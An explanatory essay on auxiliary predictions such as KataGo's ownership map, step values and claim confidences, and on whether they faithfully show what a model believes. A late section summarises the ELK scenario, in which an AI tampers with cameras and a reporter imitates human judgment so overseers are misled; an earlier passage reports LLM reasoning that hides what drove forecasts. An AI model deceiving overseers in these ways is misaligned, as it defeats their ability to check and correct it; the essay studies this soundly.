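# Dense auxiliary predictions as evidence of what a model believes

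## Predictions that accompany a decision

An auxiliary prediction is an output that an AI model gives alongside its main decision or verdict, and that has its own training target. Auxiliary predictions are dense when the model makes one for every part of the case, such as every point on a game board or every claim in an answer, rather than one for the whole. They matter to an overseer (a person or system that checks a model's work and can act on what it finds) because a single verdict gives the overseer little to check. If the verdict is wrong, it doesn't show where the mistake is. Programs that play the board game Go are the clearest example of dense auxiliary predictions.

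In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A group stays on the board while at least one empty point touches it. When the opponent fills the last of these points, the whole group is removed. Under John Tromp and Bill Taylor's rules in *The game of Go*, a player's score is the number of points her stones occupy plus the number of empty points that only her colour surrounds. White usually receives a few extra points for moving second. Players call a group alive if the opponent cannot capture it, and dead if it cannot escape capture.

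In an invented example, KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019 and that outplays top professionals in ordinary games, gives Black an 85% chance of winning. It also displays an ownership map, which predicts who will hold each point at the end of the game. In the lower left, white stones surround a group of twelve black ones. The map marks those twelve points and six empty points among them as almost certainly Black's, which means it predicts that the group will live. If the group is in fact dead, Black loses those 18 points and White gains them. The score difference moves by 36, so a Black lead of 10 becomes a loss by 26. A player reviewing the game can do little with the 85% figure, but she can look at that corner and work out whether White can capture the group.

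Go players use KataGo this way. It became popular for game analysis partly because it estimates score and ownership, according to *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that supplied the computing power.

The map forecasts how the game will end, so it is harder to read than a picture of the present board. Wu, posting as lightvector, showed an early network's maps of common corner openings in *Predicted ownership heatmaps*. The points under Black's own stones were about 90% Black. But an empty point close to one black corner stone leaned towards White, because in the network's preferred continuations White often plays there later and keeps the point. Wu also warned that ownership carried little weight in training, so the map "might not be entirely accurate".

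### From one board to several outputs

KataGo's neural network has a shared body, called the trunk, and several small output branches, called heads. Its input is a grid of numbers that record, for each point on the board, whether there is a stone, whose it is and a few facts about its surroundings. Each layer of the trunk then computes new numbers for every point from the numbers at that point and its neighbours. Some layers also use averages over the whole board, so the result at one point can depend on stones far away. In the largest network described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the trunk ends with 256 numbers for each point.

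All the heads start from those numbers. One turns them into the policy, a probability for each possible move. Another turns them into the value, the predicted outcome from the current position, such as the probability of winning. A further branch reduces the numbers at each point to a single number between −1 and 1, the predicted ownership, where 1 means the point will belong to the player to move and −1 means it will belong to the opponent. On this scale, a 90% chance of owning a point is 0.8.

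The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. Once a game is over, its winner and the final owner of every point are matters of record, and they serve as targets. A loss is a number that measures how far an output lies from its target. If the value head gave the eventual winner a probability of 0.8, the usual loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22; if it gave 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Training adds up the losses of all the heads, each with a weight that the developer chooses:

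$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\,L_{\text{value}} + w\,L_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

It then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower L, and repeats this over millions of positions. Corrections from every head change the trunk, so the ownership target shapes the trunk output that the policy and value heads use, even if nothing later uses the ownership prediction.

Some developers discard the extra heads after training. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has one head that predicts the policy at the next move and another that predicts the remaining length of the game, with loss weights of 0.15 and 0.1. Both heads shape the trunk during training and are removed for deployment. The prizewinning robot controller in *Learning to Fold* (2026) keeps such heads and uses two of their outputs, the predicted success and completion of the task, as its value function. Seeing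 an auxiliary prediction on a screen therefore isn't enough to tell whether the system uses it or whether it is only left over from training.

KataGo does not simply play the move with the highest policy probability. It first runs a tree search, which tries out moves and replies and evaluates the positions they lead to. Wu explained the idea in plain terms in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*: the network suggests promising moves, the search plays them out, and the network then evaluates the resulting positions. From each position the search follows the move c with the highest score on this formula:

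$$V(c) + k\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

V(c) is the average value of the positions the search has found so far beyond that move, P(c) is the move's policy probability, N(c) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and k is a constant, 1.1 in KataGo. Suppose the search has made 100 tries. Move A has value 0.55, policy 0.6 and 80 tries, which gives a score of about 0.63. Move B has value 0.50, policy 0.1 and only 4 tries, which gives 0.72. The search tries B next, although B has the lower value so far. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there. The search chooses a better move than the network alone would, and the network then trains on that choice.

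The formula includes the policy and the value but not ownership, so a player who sees the ownership map cannot assume that it influenced the choice of move. The map has a weaker connection to that choice, through the trunk it shares with the policy and value outputs.

### Steps of a solution and claims in an answer

When a language model solves a mathematics problem in steps, the step value is the estimated probability that the solution will end correctly, given the steps so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes it as $q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\le t})$, where x is the problem and $s_{\le t}$ the steps up to number t. A process reward model estimates this value at each step without access to later ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that developers can create its training targets by having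 a language model finish the solution several times from the same step and taking the fraction of correct answers; six out of eight gives 0.75. If the value then falls to 0.10 after step five, an overseer can check the solution there. The value estimates the outcome and does not directly measure whether the step is correct. It can be high after a wrong step that the solver is likely to repair, or low after a correct step towards a dead end. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes step correctness from the likely outcome and trains its models on whether each step is correct.

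The third case is a written answer, such as a short biography. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to divide its answer into separately verifiable claims ("X was born in Y") and to give each a confidence between 0 and 1. An overseer can then act on each number separately. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists the options: accept the answer, reject it, look up evidence for the doubtful claims, or pass the case to a human. If the numbers are accurate, accepting a claim scored 0.85 carries about a 15% risk of error, whereas a score of 0.85 for a whole answer averages over sentences of very different reliability. In this second system, the scores come from a verifier separate from the model that wrote the answer. Process reward models are also often separate from the solver they grade. Such scores may predict errors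 very well, but they come from outside the computation that produced the answer.

### Two questions about the same output

A prediction may help make the model's errors legible, meaning that an overseer can find and locate them from what the model shows. This is different from the prediction being faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produces the decision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for explanations of neural networks in general, which it says must both track the computation the model uses and be simple enough for a researcher to inspect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

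An auxiliary output can help people find a model's mistakes without being faithful to how the model decides. For example, a Go program might choose its moves with one network and get its ownership map from a second, separately trained network with its own trunk. If the program neglects a group in the corner and the map marks that group as dead, a player might notice the mismatch, read out the corner and find that the program should have defended. The map would have helped the player find the error, but correcting it would not have improved the program's play, because no part of the map reached the network that chose the move.

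An output can also be faithful without its errors being legible. A program could pick each move by predicting the final owner of every point after 5,000 continuations, adding up the results and playing the move with the best total. If it printed all 5,000 maps, the output would be as faithful as possible, because every number on them enters the decision. But the maps would contain 1.8 million numbers, and a human referee with ten minutes would not find the misread group among them, though a second program might. Unlike faithfulness, the legibility of an error depends on who is looking and how much time they have.

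A language model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its decisions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model that forecasts news events from articles in its prompt. They removed articles and compared the forecasts and the written reasoning before and after. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not, so someone auditing the reasoning would have missed why the forecast changed. The figure does not carry over to ownership maps or step values, which are numerical predictions with their own targets, but the result is a reason not to assume that they faithfully reflect what drives a decision.

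*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness by prediction rather than by the computation. An explanation counts as faithful if reading it helps people predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers can apply this test without opening up the network, but it is a looser standard. In the invented program with two networks, both might have learned Go well enough to agree on most positions, and the map from one would then help a player predict the other's moves. Passing the test is evidence of faithfulness in the stricter sense, but an explanation could also pass by describing a different computation that gives the same answers.

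The difference matters most when a prediction gives no cause for alarm. An overseer who is only looking for errors can use any map that points to real ones, whatever produced it. But if the overseer wants to infer from a reassuring map that the move rests on a sound reading of the board, the map must also be faithful.

### Calibration and discrimination

Predictions can be judged on their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct items above wrong ones. Neither measures faithfulness, because both compare the predictions with the facts rather than with the model's inner workings.

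A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Zero is perfect, though the result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn correct item has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

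Suppose a model writes an answer with ten claims, of which seven are true and three false, and gives every claim a confidence of 0.7. Its calibration is perfect, since 70% of the claims are true. But there are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a true claim with a false one, and all 21 are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. An overseer cannot tell from the confidences which three claims to distrust. If she has time to check three, she may as well pick them at random, and she will find 0.9 errors on average. The table compares this model with two others that write the same ten claims, with a separate bin for each confidence level.

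| Confidence in the ten claims | Calibration error | AUROC | Errors found by checking the three lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 on average |
| 0.8 for five (four true), 0.6 for five (three true) | 0 | 0.62 | 1.2 on average |
| 0.99 for the seven true, 0.95 for the three false | 0.29 | 1 | 3 |

The model in the last row is badly overconfident, but it is by far the most useful to someone who can make only three checks. Its overconfidence would mislead her only if she trusted the numbers as stated and accepted everything above 0.9. Calibration matters when an overseer applies a fixed threshold, and discrimination matters when she has limited time and must decide what to check first.

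A model's confidence can be well calibrated but rank its answers poorly, or the reverse. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model with 30% accuracy that reports 30% confidence on every item. It has almost no calibration error, but its confidence ranks the items no better than chance. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that is right half the time. An estimator that always returns 0.5 has a calibration error of zero. One that returns 0.75 for every correct answer and 0.25 for every wrong one has an error of 0.25, although it separates the two perfectly. *Calibration* notes that a medical risk model can likewise rank patients well and still overestimate every patient's risk.

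Dense predictions about a single case tend to be right or wrong together. The predictions for the eighteen points in the lower left of the Go board, for example, depend almost entirely on whether one group lives. If the map gives each point a 90% chance of being Black's and the group dies, all eighteen predictions fail, but that alone doesn't show that the map is poorly calibrated. Testing its calibration requires many games with many different groups, to see whether Black ends up with about 90% of the points given a 90% chance.

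## Splitting a verdict into parts

The points of a Go board are parts of the result in an exact sense, because the final score is a sum over them. Let $o_i$ be 1 if Black owns point i at the end of the game, −1 if White owns it and 0 if they share it. Let k be the komi, White's extra points for moving second, usually 7.5. Black's final score is then

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{361} o_i - k$$

and Black wins if S is above zero. During the game nobody knows the $o_i$, but the ownership map estimates the expected value of each. Since the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations,

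$$E[S] = \sum_{i=1}^{361} E[o_i] - k.$$

This holds however strongly the points depend on one another. Suppose the ownership of eighteen points depends on whether a single group survives, and each point has a 90% chance of being Black's (0.8 on the map). Together they add 18 × 0.8 = 14.4 points to the expected score, exactly as they would if they were independent. An accurate map therefore determines the expected score.

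The map does not determine the probability of winning. Suppose Black has 164 settled points and White has 157, so that Black trails by 0.5 after komi. The remaining 40 points form two regions of 20, and each region goes as a whole to Black or to White with probability one half. The map is 0 at all 40 points, and Black's expected score is −0.5. Black must take both regions to win, and the chance of that depends on how the two outcomes are correlated.

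| How the two regions go | Black's possible final scores | Expected score | Black's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the same player | +39.5 (50%), −40.5 (50%) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independently | +39.5 (25%), −0.5 (50%), −40.5 (25%) | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always one to each player | −0.5 (100%) | −0.5 | 0 |

Any of these can happen on a real board. Two black groups may both depend on capturing the same white stones, so they live or die together. White may also threaten both groups with one move, leaving Black time to save only one. Black's win probability here is (1 + ρ)/4, where ρ is the correlation between the two regions, and the map contains no information about ρ. With a komi of 6.5, Black would lead by 0.5 on the settled points and would need only one region. The win probabilities would then be 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for ρ = 1, 0 and −1. When the regions always split, the one-point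 change in komi shifts the expected score by only one point but turns a certain loss into a certain win.

The expected score can even be negative for the player who is more likely to win. Suppose Black trails by 14.5 on the settled points and has one unsettled group worth 20 points, with a 70% chance of living. Black wins by 5.5 if the group lives and loses by 34.5 if it dies. The map's value is 0.4 at each of the group's points, so the expected score is −14.5 + 8 = −6.5, even though Black has a 70% chance of winning. It is therefore not necessarily a mistake if the map adds up to a lead for White while the program gives Black the better chance of winning.

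Written answers have the same limitation. Adding up the confidence in each claim gives the expected number of true claims, but not the chance that all of them are true. Each step value already estimates the outcome of the whole solution, so it is not one part of a sum.

### From one prediction to one for each point

Researchers trained networks to predict the fate of each point long before KataGo. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, began with a network that predicted only the margin of victory on a 9-by-9 board. It needed 659,000 games of self-play to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program. They then built a network that predicted what would happen to every point and evaluated the position from those predictions. It narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play.

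That is a factor of about 220, but the per-point targets don't explain all of it. The second network also had a structure suited to Go. For example, it applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole board and treated a position with the colours swapped as equivalent, while the first network had to learn such regularities. The argument for the targets is still good. In chess, few pieces are left at the end, but Go stones mostly stay where the players put them, so the final board holds far more information about the game than the name of the winner.

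A program that evaluates positions by adding up expected ownership optimizes for expected score, so it would rate all three cases in the table equally. A map of single points doesn't show how the fates of different points vary together. Schraudolph and colleagues planned to train a later network to predict this, in order to work out which stones are connected.

*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Ti-Rong Wu, I-Chen Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that predicts an ownership map and 41 win probabilities, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. Black's win probability at a given komi is the probability that Black's lead on the board exceeds it, so the difference between two neighbouring values is the probability of one exact lead. The network therefore predicts a distribution over the total lead. In one position, it gave Black a 59.9% chance of winning at a komi of 2.5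 and 51.2% at 3.5, which implies an 8.7% probability of a lead of exactly 3 points. The game ended with that lead. The probability of a 4-point lead was only 0.1%, because even leads are rare on a board with an odd number of points.

Such a network could distinguish the three cases in the table, since its win probability at a komi of 7.5 would differ in each, but it would not show which regions were responsible. *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) obtains a similar curve much more efficiently by assuming that win probability is an S-shaped function of komi with two parameters. This requires only one more output than a single win probability does.

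The Taiwanese experiments also give some idea of what each kind of output contributes. On 10,000 games between strong human players, adding the map to a plain value network barely changed the average error of its predicted result (0.3537 against 0.3539), while adding the 41 win probabilities reduced it to 0.3461. The program with the map still won 60.6% or 66.6% of 500 games against the plain program (the paper's cross-table gives both figures). So the map improved play without making the win probability noticeably more accurate on human games. Adding the map to a program that already had the 41 win probabilities brought no clear further gain. The program with both won 52.8% of games, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points.

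Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues then compared the map with the win probability in 2,000 positions from human games. In about 12% of them, the sum of the map put one player ahead and the win probability favoured the other. They concluded that the map gives clues to the win probability, but that one cannot derive the win probability directly from the map. Some of these positions may resemble the group with a 70% chance of living, where both outputs are right. In others, one of the outputs must have been wrong, perhaps only slightly in a close game. The comparison does not distinguish these cases.

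### KataGo's ownership and score heads

KataGo predicts both the ownership map and the distribution of the final score. In its 20-block network, the value branch reduces the 256 numbers at each point to 48. One more step turns these into the predicted ownership of that point. The network also averages the same numbers over the whole board and uses the averages to compute the win probability and, through separate layers, a probability for each of 842 possible final scores. The score prediction therefore does not come from adding up the ownership map, although both start from the same 48 numbers per point.

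David Wu trains these outputs with three main additions to the loss. The ownership loss is

$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{c} a_{i,c}\,\ln \hat a_{i,c}$$

where b is the width of the board and c is a player. The target $a_{i,c}$ is 1 if that player finally owns point i, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it, and $\hat a_{i,c}$ is the predicted probability. Dividing by $b^2$, the number of points, makes this 1.5 times the average loss per point. For the score, let $p(x)$ be 1 for the actual final score and 0 for every other, and let $\hat p(x)$ be the predicted probability of score x. The two score losses are

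$$-0.02\sum_x p(x)\,\ln \hat p(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.02\sum_x\Big(\sum_{y<x}\big[p(y)-\hat p(y)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The left-hand loss rewards only the probability placed on the true score. If the network gives the true score a probability of 10% and puts the other 90% on a single wrong score, this loss is 0.046 however far away the wrong score is. The right-hand loss compares cumulative probabilities, so it grows with the distance. It is about 0.03 if the wrong score is 2 points away and 0.65 if it is 40 points away. Together, the two losses train the network to predict the exact score when it can and a nearby score otherwise.

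Two smaller terms, each with a weight of 0.004, train outputs that give the mean and standard deviation of the score distribution. Their targets are computed from the network's own predicted distribution, not from the finished game. A last term, with a weight of 0.0005, limits an internal scaling factor to keep training stable. Wu mostly guessed the weights because he lacked the resources to tune them carefully. He wanted the auxiliary terms to affect the network roughly 10% to 40% as strongly as the main policy and value terms.

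He added the ownership loss because a binary result doesn't show the network which part of the board it misjudged. Suppose KataGo gives Black an 85% chance of winning, and Black then loses because a group in the lower left dies. The value loss, which also has a weight of 1.5, is 1.5 × 1.90 = 2.85. It would be the same if Black had lost through a misreading in the upper right, so the network needs many games to learn which features of the position it misjudged. Suppose also that the ownership map had given Black a 90% chance at each of the eighteen points in the lower left, and had given the correct player a 99% chance everywhere else. Those eighteen points add 0.17 to the ownership loss and the other 343 together add only 0.014, so more than nine tenths of the ownership loss comes from the 5% of the board where the mistake was.

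Wu draws a rule of thumb from this. When a target is a sum of smaller events, or requires all or any one of them to happen, also training a network to predict those events is likely to help because the feedback is more local.

Targets of this kind require a finished board. In KataGo's training games, neither side resigns, even in a hopeless position. If the losing side's win probability stays below 5% for five turns in a row, the program reduces its search to finish the game with less computation. The Taiwanese team likewise continued their self-play games until every point had an owner. Schraudolph and colleagues had the same problem with records of human games, since people stop playing once they agree who has won. They discarded games with early resignations and had Wally play out the remaining games.

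To measure how much the ownership and score targets help, Wu trained KataGo without them for about two days and compared it with the full version at the same amount of self-play computation. The full version reached 1329 on the Elo scale, a rating computed from game results, and the version without the targets reached 1139. With a gap of 190 points, the stronger player should win about 75% of games. The weaker version needed about 1.65 times as much training as the full version to reach 1139. Wu also removed five other components one at a time, and none of those removals weakened KataGo as much. The targets still helped at the end of the runs, when the networks played at about the level of human professionals.

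The experiment removed the ownership and score targets together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from ownership alone. It also doesn't test whether the targets help by locating mistakes, only whether they help. Any extra target adds information to the training data, and KataGo trained 1.30 times as fast when it also learned to predict the opponent's next move, which isn't part of the final score.

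Wu added the ownership and score heads to make the network learn faster, not for oversight. He had people's game analysis in mind elsewhere in the design, for instance when he trained the network on unusual komi and badly played openings, but he justifies these targets in his paper by their effect on training. KataGo's introductory page lists the territory and score estimates as a help to players who analyse games, and they are useful for that. But the ownership loss rewards only accuracy at each point, not a map that is easy to read or that makes a bad move easier to spot.

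### Whether the map adds up to the score

Because KataGo predicts the parts and the total separately, a user can check them against each other by adding up the ownership map, subtracting the komi and comparing the result with the predicted score. When a forum user asked in 2019 whether this would work, lightvector (David Wu) replied that the sum would estimate the score, but not necessarily well. Small errors at single points can accumulate unless training also rewards the network for getting the sum right.

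The size of the problem depends on whether the errors cancel. If the map is one percentage point too favourable to Black everywhere, each point is off by 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is too small to notice, but the sum is off by 7.2 points, about as much as the komi. If errors of the same size randomly favour Black at some points and White at others, the sum is typically off by only 0.4 points. Wu told the forum that he was working on a remedy, but the loss he published in 2020 still has no term that ties the sum of the map to the predicted score.

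KataGo reports two scores, so the user must also choose the right one. KataGo's analysis engine documentation defines one as the average final score when the program plays against itself, and the other, the lead, as the number of points the leading player would have to give up to make the game even. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, lightvector explained why they differ, using a position where a safe move leads to a certain loss by about 4 points, while a risky move occasionally wins but loses by 20 on average. A program that plays to maximize its chance of winning takes the risk. Its average final score is then −20, although it would need only 4 more points for an even game.

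The map forecasts the end of those self-play games, so its sum should match the average final score, not the lead. In the documentation's sample output, the leading player's average final score is 10.5 points and her lead is 8.2. A perfect map for that position would add up to 10.5 after komi, and a user who compared it with the lead would mistake the 2.3-point gap for an error. This is easy to do because Wu had KataGo report the lead in the field that most analysis programs display. The search still uses the average final score when choosing moves.

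If the user compares the right numbers and they still disagree, at least one of the outputs is wrong, because the expected total must equal the sum of the expected parts. The user can't tell from the disagreement alone which output is wrong or where the error is, since a gap of 7 points could come from one misjudged group or from a slight bias across the whole board. The size of the gap can be a hint. If the map is 30 points more favourable to Black than the score is, and the map marks one black group of 18 points as safe, that group is a sensible place to start reading, because its death would change the score by 36 points. Even then, the move that KataGo recommends may be good, since a wrong forecast for one corner need not affect a decision elsewhere.

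Agreement between the map and the score is weaker evidence. The map may wrongly mark one 18-point group as alive and another as dead, so that the two errors cancel in the sum. Or the network may mistake a dead group for a living one, in which case the map and the score may both give Black the same false lead. Such shared errors could easily happen in KataGo, because both outputs depend on the same 48 numbers per point and are trained on the same games. Agreement also doesn't determine the win probability, as the example with two regions shows.

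The check is informative only if the two outputs could have disagreed. In a program that computes its score by adding up the map, they always match, even when every point on the map is wrong. Comparing KataGo's stated mean score with the mean of its predicted score distribution is nearly as uninformative, because training pushes the first towards the second whether or not the distribution is accurate. The loss has no such link between the map and the score, and training fits each to finished games separately. Their agreement is therefore at least some evidence that the network has learned how the points relate to the total.

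## When a prediction counts as a belief

Go players often say that KataGo thinks a group is alive. They usually mean that the ownership map marks the group's points as safe, which is a claim about only one of the network's outputs. They could also mean that the network's internal numbers contain this information, or that the program plays as though the group were alive. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a program may display a group as alive but play as though it were dead.

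To see what a network's internal numbers contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from them. To see what a system acts on, they study its choices. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did both with gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, and also asked the model directly about its situation. The model had to cross a small grid drawn in text, picking up a key and opening a door on the way. Probes estimated its belief about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From its moves, the researchers inferred how much it valued each state. They then calculated how much value each move a lost compared with the best move under the decoded belief q:

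$$R = \max_{a'} E_{s\sim q}\,[g(s,a')] - E_{s\sim q}\,[g(s,a)]$$

Here g(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that move a leads to from state s. If R is zero, the move fits the decoded belief. Over 3,194 decisions, R averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. So moves fitted the decoded belief better after reasoning, even though that belief had become vaguer. In states the probes had not seen in training, they came within one cell of the model's position 60.8% of the time after reasoning, down from 95.5% before it. The inferred values are the least reliable part of this measurement. They predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model values.

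Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, define belief by behaviour alone. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If the model has a belief about the case, a single number inferred from some of its answers should predict the rest. For the most capable models it did, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalized form of AUROC, and their stated probabilities measured that number fairly well. The result is encouraging for language models but doesn't carry over to Go programs, because a language model gives its probabilities and decisions through the same text output, whereas KataGo's map and moves come from different heads.

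### Four criteria, applied to the ownership map

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) instead propose that a representation inside the network is like a belief to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They wrote the criteria for language models, but these also fit a Go network well. The trunk's activations are the representation, and the ownership head decodes them.

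Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true where we would expect the model to know the answer. For probabilities, the standard is a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the ownership loss, which gives the best expected score for predicting the true probability. If a point has a 90% chance of being Black's, predicting 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.33, while 0.8 gives 0.36 and 0.99 gives 0.47. Training therefore pushes the map towards accuracy, but most points are easy. Late in a game, a map could usually be right by assigning every occupied point to the colour of the stone on it, without judging which groups live. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar problem with probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to detect whether a language model takes a sentence to be true. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts but only 40–60% accurate on sentences such as "Paris is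 not the capital of France", because the original data contained no negations. For an ownership map, the informative positions are those where a group looks settled but is dead.

Beliefs are coherent if they fit together and don't change when someone rephrases the question. Rotating a Go board is like rephrasing a question, so the map should rotate with it and otherwise stay the same, but networks don't do this automatically. In one artificial position, turning the board changed the probability of passing by a factor of two to three in Leela Zero, an open-source Go program. Stones in a solid chain also live or die together, so a map that gave one end a 90% chance and the other 30% would be hard to make sense of, unless Black was likely to lose the chain and then retake part of the area. Herrmann and Levinstein also require beliefs about combinations of claims, but the map gives only a separate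 number for each group, not the chance that two groups both live. Even perfect coherence would not be enough, because a map that gave every point to the nearest stone would rotate correctly and treat chains consistently but be wrong about every dead group.

The ownership map does best on uniformity, which requires one way of decoding to work across subjects. KataGo applies the same ownership head to every point in every position, and Wu trained a single network on boards 9 to 19 points wide and under varying rules. The decoder is therefore uniform by design, although it could be less accurate in some kinds of position than in others. Uniformity is less certain in language models. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that the internal direction separating true from false sentences differed between positive and negative statements about the same cities.

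The last criterion, use, requires the system to rely on the representation as a belief when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the representation. Suppose they alter a language model's internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that representation. KataGo's search formula doesn't include the ownership map, so the map fails this criterion. KataGo computes the map from 48 numbers per point, and those numbers may pass because the win probability also depends on them.

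### The target and the question

A model is trained to predict a particular target, which may not be what the overseer wants to know. KataGo's ownership target comes from games the program plays against itself. In Wu's main training run, about three quarters of the moves in those games came from a quick search of 100 to 200 playouts. The ownership map therefore predicts who will hold each point at the end of the game if KataGo plays both sides in this way.

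Suppose Black could save a group with one move, but a move elsewhere is worth 30 points more. KataGo would give up the group, so its ownership map marks the group as White's. That forecast is correct, but a player would be wrong to conclude from it that the group cannot live. The map can also show a group as 95% safe because KataGo always finds the six exact replies that keep it alive, even though the amateur reviewing the game would miss the second. If the network has not learned to kill a certain kind of group, neither side tries to when it plays itself, so the group survives and the training data record it as alive.

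Step values depend in the same way on the model that finishes the solution. After a correct but difficult step, a weak model might reach the right answer in one of eight attempts and a strong model in seven of eight. The target for that step would then be 0.125 with the weak model and 0.875 with the strong one, and both would be correct.

Whether a model's confidence in a claim reflects what it believes depends largely on what counted as correct in training. If a developer marked claims as correct only when an encyclopedia supported them, true claims about obscure people would often count as wrong, and the model would learn to give them low confidence. A calibration test that used the same encyclopedia would not reveal the problem, because the model's confidence would match how often the encyclopedia supports such claims.

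### Reporters that translate and reporters that imitate

The gap between target and question is especially hard to close when people supply the labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some plans would make the footage look good by tampering with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict the footage, but people watching the footage can't see the tampering.

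A natural remedy is an auxiliary head, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. It shares the predictor's trunk and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. But the reporter could learn to answer the simple cases correctly in two ways. A direct translator puts the predictor's estimate of where the diamond is into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer.

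Human labels cannot give the translator a lower loss than the simulator. The simulator gives the answer a person would give, so it matches every label a person writes. Assuming the predictor has understood the case correctly, the translator matches the label when the person is right and is penalized when the person is wrong. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches 9,950. Removing the 50 mistakes produces a tie. The translator could do better than the simulator only on cases where the person is wrong and the label is right, and people cannot supply such labels. For example, after well-hidden tampering, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, but the simulator would report that it is safe, and so would the human label. Better-equipped labellers would catch more tampering, but a simulator of those labellers would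 match their labels just as well.

Training won't necessarily produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. But they want a method that works even in unfavourable cases, so they reject a method if they find a way it could fail. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a simulator needs little of that state beyond the predicted footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail if the reporter used the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person would put the chance that the diamond is there at 70%, the reporter could say yes in about 70% of such cases, using irrelevant details of the state to choose which ones. Its answers would vary as required, but the overseer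 would learn nothing from them that the person didn't know.

KataGo's ownership head largely avoids this problem because its labels come from finished games. If a group that every professional considers safe is captured at move 200, the label records the capture, and training would penalize a head that had learned to imitate professionals. If Wu had instead asked professionals to mark each group as alive or dead, the head might have learned to predict their opinions. Claim confidences carry the same risk when human raters decide which claims count as correct.

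### Ownership in networks without an ownership head

Training the ownership head also changes the trunk, so an accurate ownership map doesn't show that the network would have represented ownership without that training. Before KataGo, David Wu trained networks on human games to predict only the next move, not the winner, the score or the owner of any point. In one of them, the policy head computed 16 grids of numbers and summarized each over the whole board, so that distant events could influence the choice of move. When he displayed the grids, one was active in areas that the player to move controlled, and another in the opponent's areas. In a later network, one grid resembled a rough map of territory and treated a surrounded white group as dead.

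Wu guessed that the network used these grids to judge who was ahead, and so whether to play safely or take risks. He found that removing the whole-board summaries from the policy head made a network's move predictions worse, so the summaries had some use. But he removed all of them at once, not just the ones about territory. He also identified the grids by eye and did not compare them with final boards. Still, it makes sense that territory would appear there, since good players choose moves partly by who controls which parts of the board.

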